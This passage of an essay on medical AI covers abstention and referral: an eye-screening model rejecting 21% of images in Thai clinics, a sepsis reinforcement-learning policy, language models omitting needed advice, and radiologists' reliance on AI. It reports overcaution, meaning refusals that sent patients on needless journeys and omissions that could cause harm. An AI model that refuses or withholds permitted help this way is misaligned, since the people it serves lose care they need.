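Work can also move from one group of staff to another. With Google's model as second reader, ordinary readings fell by 46%, but disputed cases that needed a further opinion rose by 60%. Some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not settle disputes, so radiologists there could end up busier.

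### Photographs that the model refuses

Abstention can be a heavy burden on patients, as it was in screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand. Nurses there photograph the back of the eye to look for the disease, which can lead to blindness if it goes undetected. In a 2020 study of a Google model at 11 Thai clinics, Beede and colleagues found that the model rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images (21%) because their quality was too low.

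The model was trained on good photographs, so refusing to grade dark or blurred ones was the kind of caution the argument supports. But many clinics could not darken the room enough to take a good picture. Under the study's rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see an eye specialist at another site, which could mean a long journey and the loss of a day's pay. Nurses were frustrated because they could see no disease in some of the rejected images, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

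If 5% of the patients with rejected images needed a specialist, 19 out of 20 would travel for nothing, and some of those who did need one might not go. A patient who stays at home gets no diagnosis, which may be worse than an uncertain one. The programme later changed the rule so that specialists would first review the rejected images with the patients' records. This kept the caution without making every patient with a rejected image travel.

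### Treating sepsis one step at a time

Sepsis treatment is a series of decisions, and an early mistake can make later decisions harder. Too much fluid on the first day, for example, can fill the lungs and rule out treatments that would have been safe. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy called the AI Clinician on records of about 17,000 intensive care stays. It sorted patients into 750 states and every four hours recommended one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

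The team estimated that the policy would do better than doctors. Patients also died least often when their doctors' doses matched the policy's recommendations. That is weak evidence, because a doctor may choose an unusual dose when a patient is already doing badly.

Critics, including Jeter and colleagues in 2019, objected that the policy recommended treatments that doctors rarely gave to such patients. The 750 states and 25 treatments make 18,750 combinations. Even if every stay supplied 18 decisions, covering three days, the records would contain only about 16 examples of each combination on average. Doctors strongly prefer some treatments to others, so the rare ones have fewer examples than that, and one of them can look best by luck.

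Testing such a policy on old records is just as hard. A stay shows what the policy would have achieved only if the doctor made the same choices. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each of the 18 steps, they would agree on all of them in about 1 in 262,000 stays, so a dataset of 17,000 stays would probably contain none. Statisticians can use partial matches, but only with further assumptions about how patients respond.

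In 2022, Kaushik and colleagues applied Conservative Q-Learning to sepsis records and got a policy closer to what doctors do than ordinary Q-learning produced. The conservative policy's advice is easier to check because more patients have received the treatments it recommends, but being close to current practice does not make it an improvement.

Fatemi and colleagues took another approach in 2021. Their system warns doctors against treatments that are likely to lead to a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does next, and leaves the choice among the other treatments to the doctor. This directly addresses premise 5 because it focuses on mistakes that cannot be undone. However, the system still has to learn from the same kind of records which states are hopeless.

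### Language models with half the facts

A language model that gives medical advice often knows less about the patient than the person asking. In the AbstentionBench tests described earlier, some models hardly ever abstained on medical questions that lacked essential facts. Bean and colleagues showed in 2025 how much missing information can matter when members of the public ask the questions. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and had some of them consult a language model. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full scenario, but people who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5%.

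One reason was that users left out important symptoms. Declining to answer would protect such a user from a wrong diagnosis but would not reveal the missing symptom. Asking the user about it might, so that is often the best fallback when this kind of information is missing.

Withholding advice can also harm patients. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu and colleagues tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had consulted a specialist. Experts judged which actions would help or harm each patient. The worst model's advice could have caused severe harm in 22% of cases, and about three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Training a model to say less could therefore make it more dangerous. The best models were safer than the generalist doctors in the comparison, so always deferring to such a doctor would not have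 been the safest policy.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may generate better questions. Harmful omissions will remain a problem for any model whose designers count only the harm caused by its output.

### What clinicians do with a referral

The model's opinion can distort a clinician's judgment of a referred case. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by showing 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Clinicians who are this easily swayed can't be relied on to catch a model's confident mistakes.

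Doctors can also rely on a model too little. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini describe both too much and too little reliance as obstacles to using AI for second opinions. The Scottish study may contain examples of too little. Its model flagged 1,345 women whom the normal process had cleared. Reviewers recalled 55 of them, 11 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the other 1,290. They spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases. Most of the dismissals were probably right, since reviewers often found that an area had not changed since an earlier mammogram. But de Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three years of follow-up that would show how many of the dismissed women had cancer.

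Withholding the model's opinion at first may help. In the Scottish study, the normal readers finished before anyone saw it, so it could not influence their first judgment. But this saves no time on that reading, because a doctor must read the case before learning whether the model could have handled it.

Another option is to flag an uncertain case if either the radiologist or the model flags it. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026) reports a test of this rule. Sensitivity rose from 54.8% for unaided radiologists to 83.9%, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, rose from 83.6% to 91.1%. Flagging more cases cannot by itself reduce false alarms, so the gain in specificity must have another cause, perhaps better judgments by radiologists who had seen the model's output.

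Referral also changes the cases that clinicians see. CoDoC's results rely on past readings by radiologists who saw the normal mixture of easy and difficult images. If a model took over the easy ones, radiologists would spend the day on difficult images, with more cancers among them. They might become more alert or more tired. A hospital could find out by secretly including cases with known diagnoses among the referrals and checking how often its radiologists get them right.
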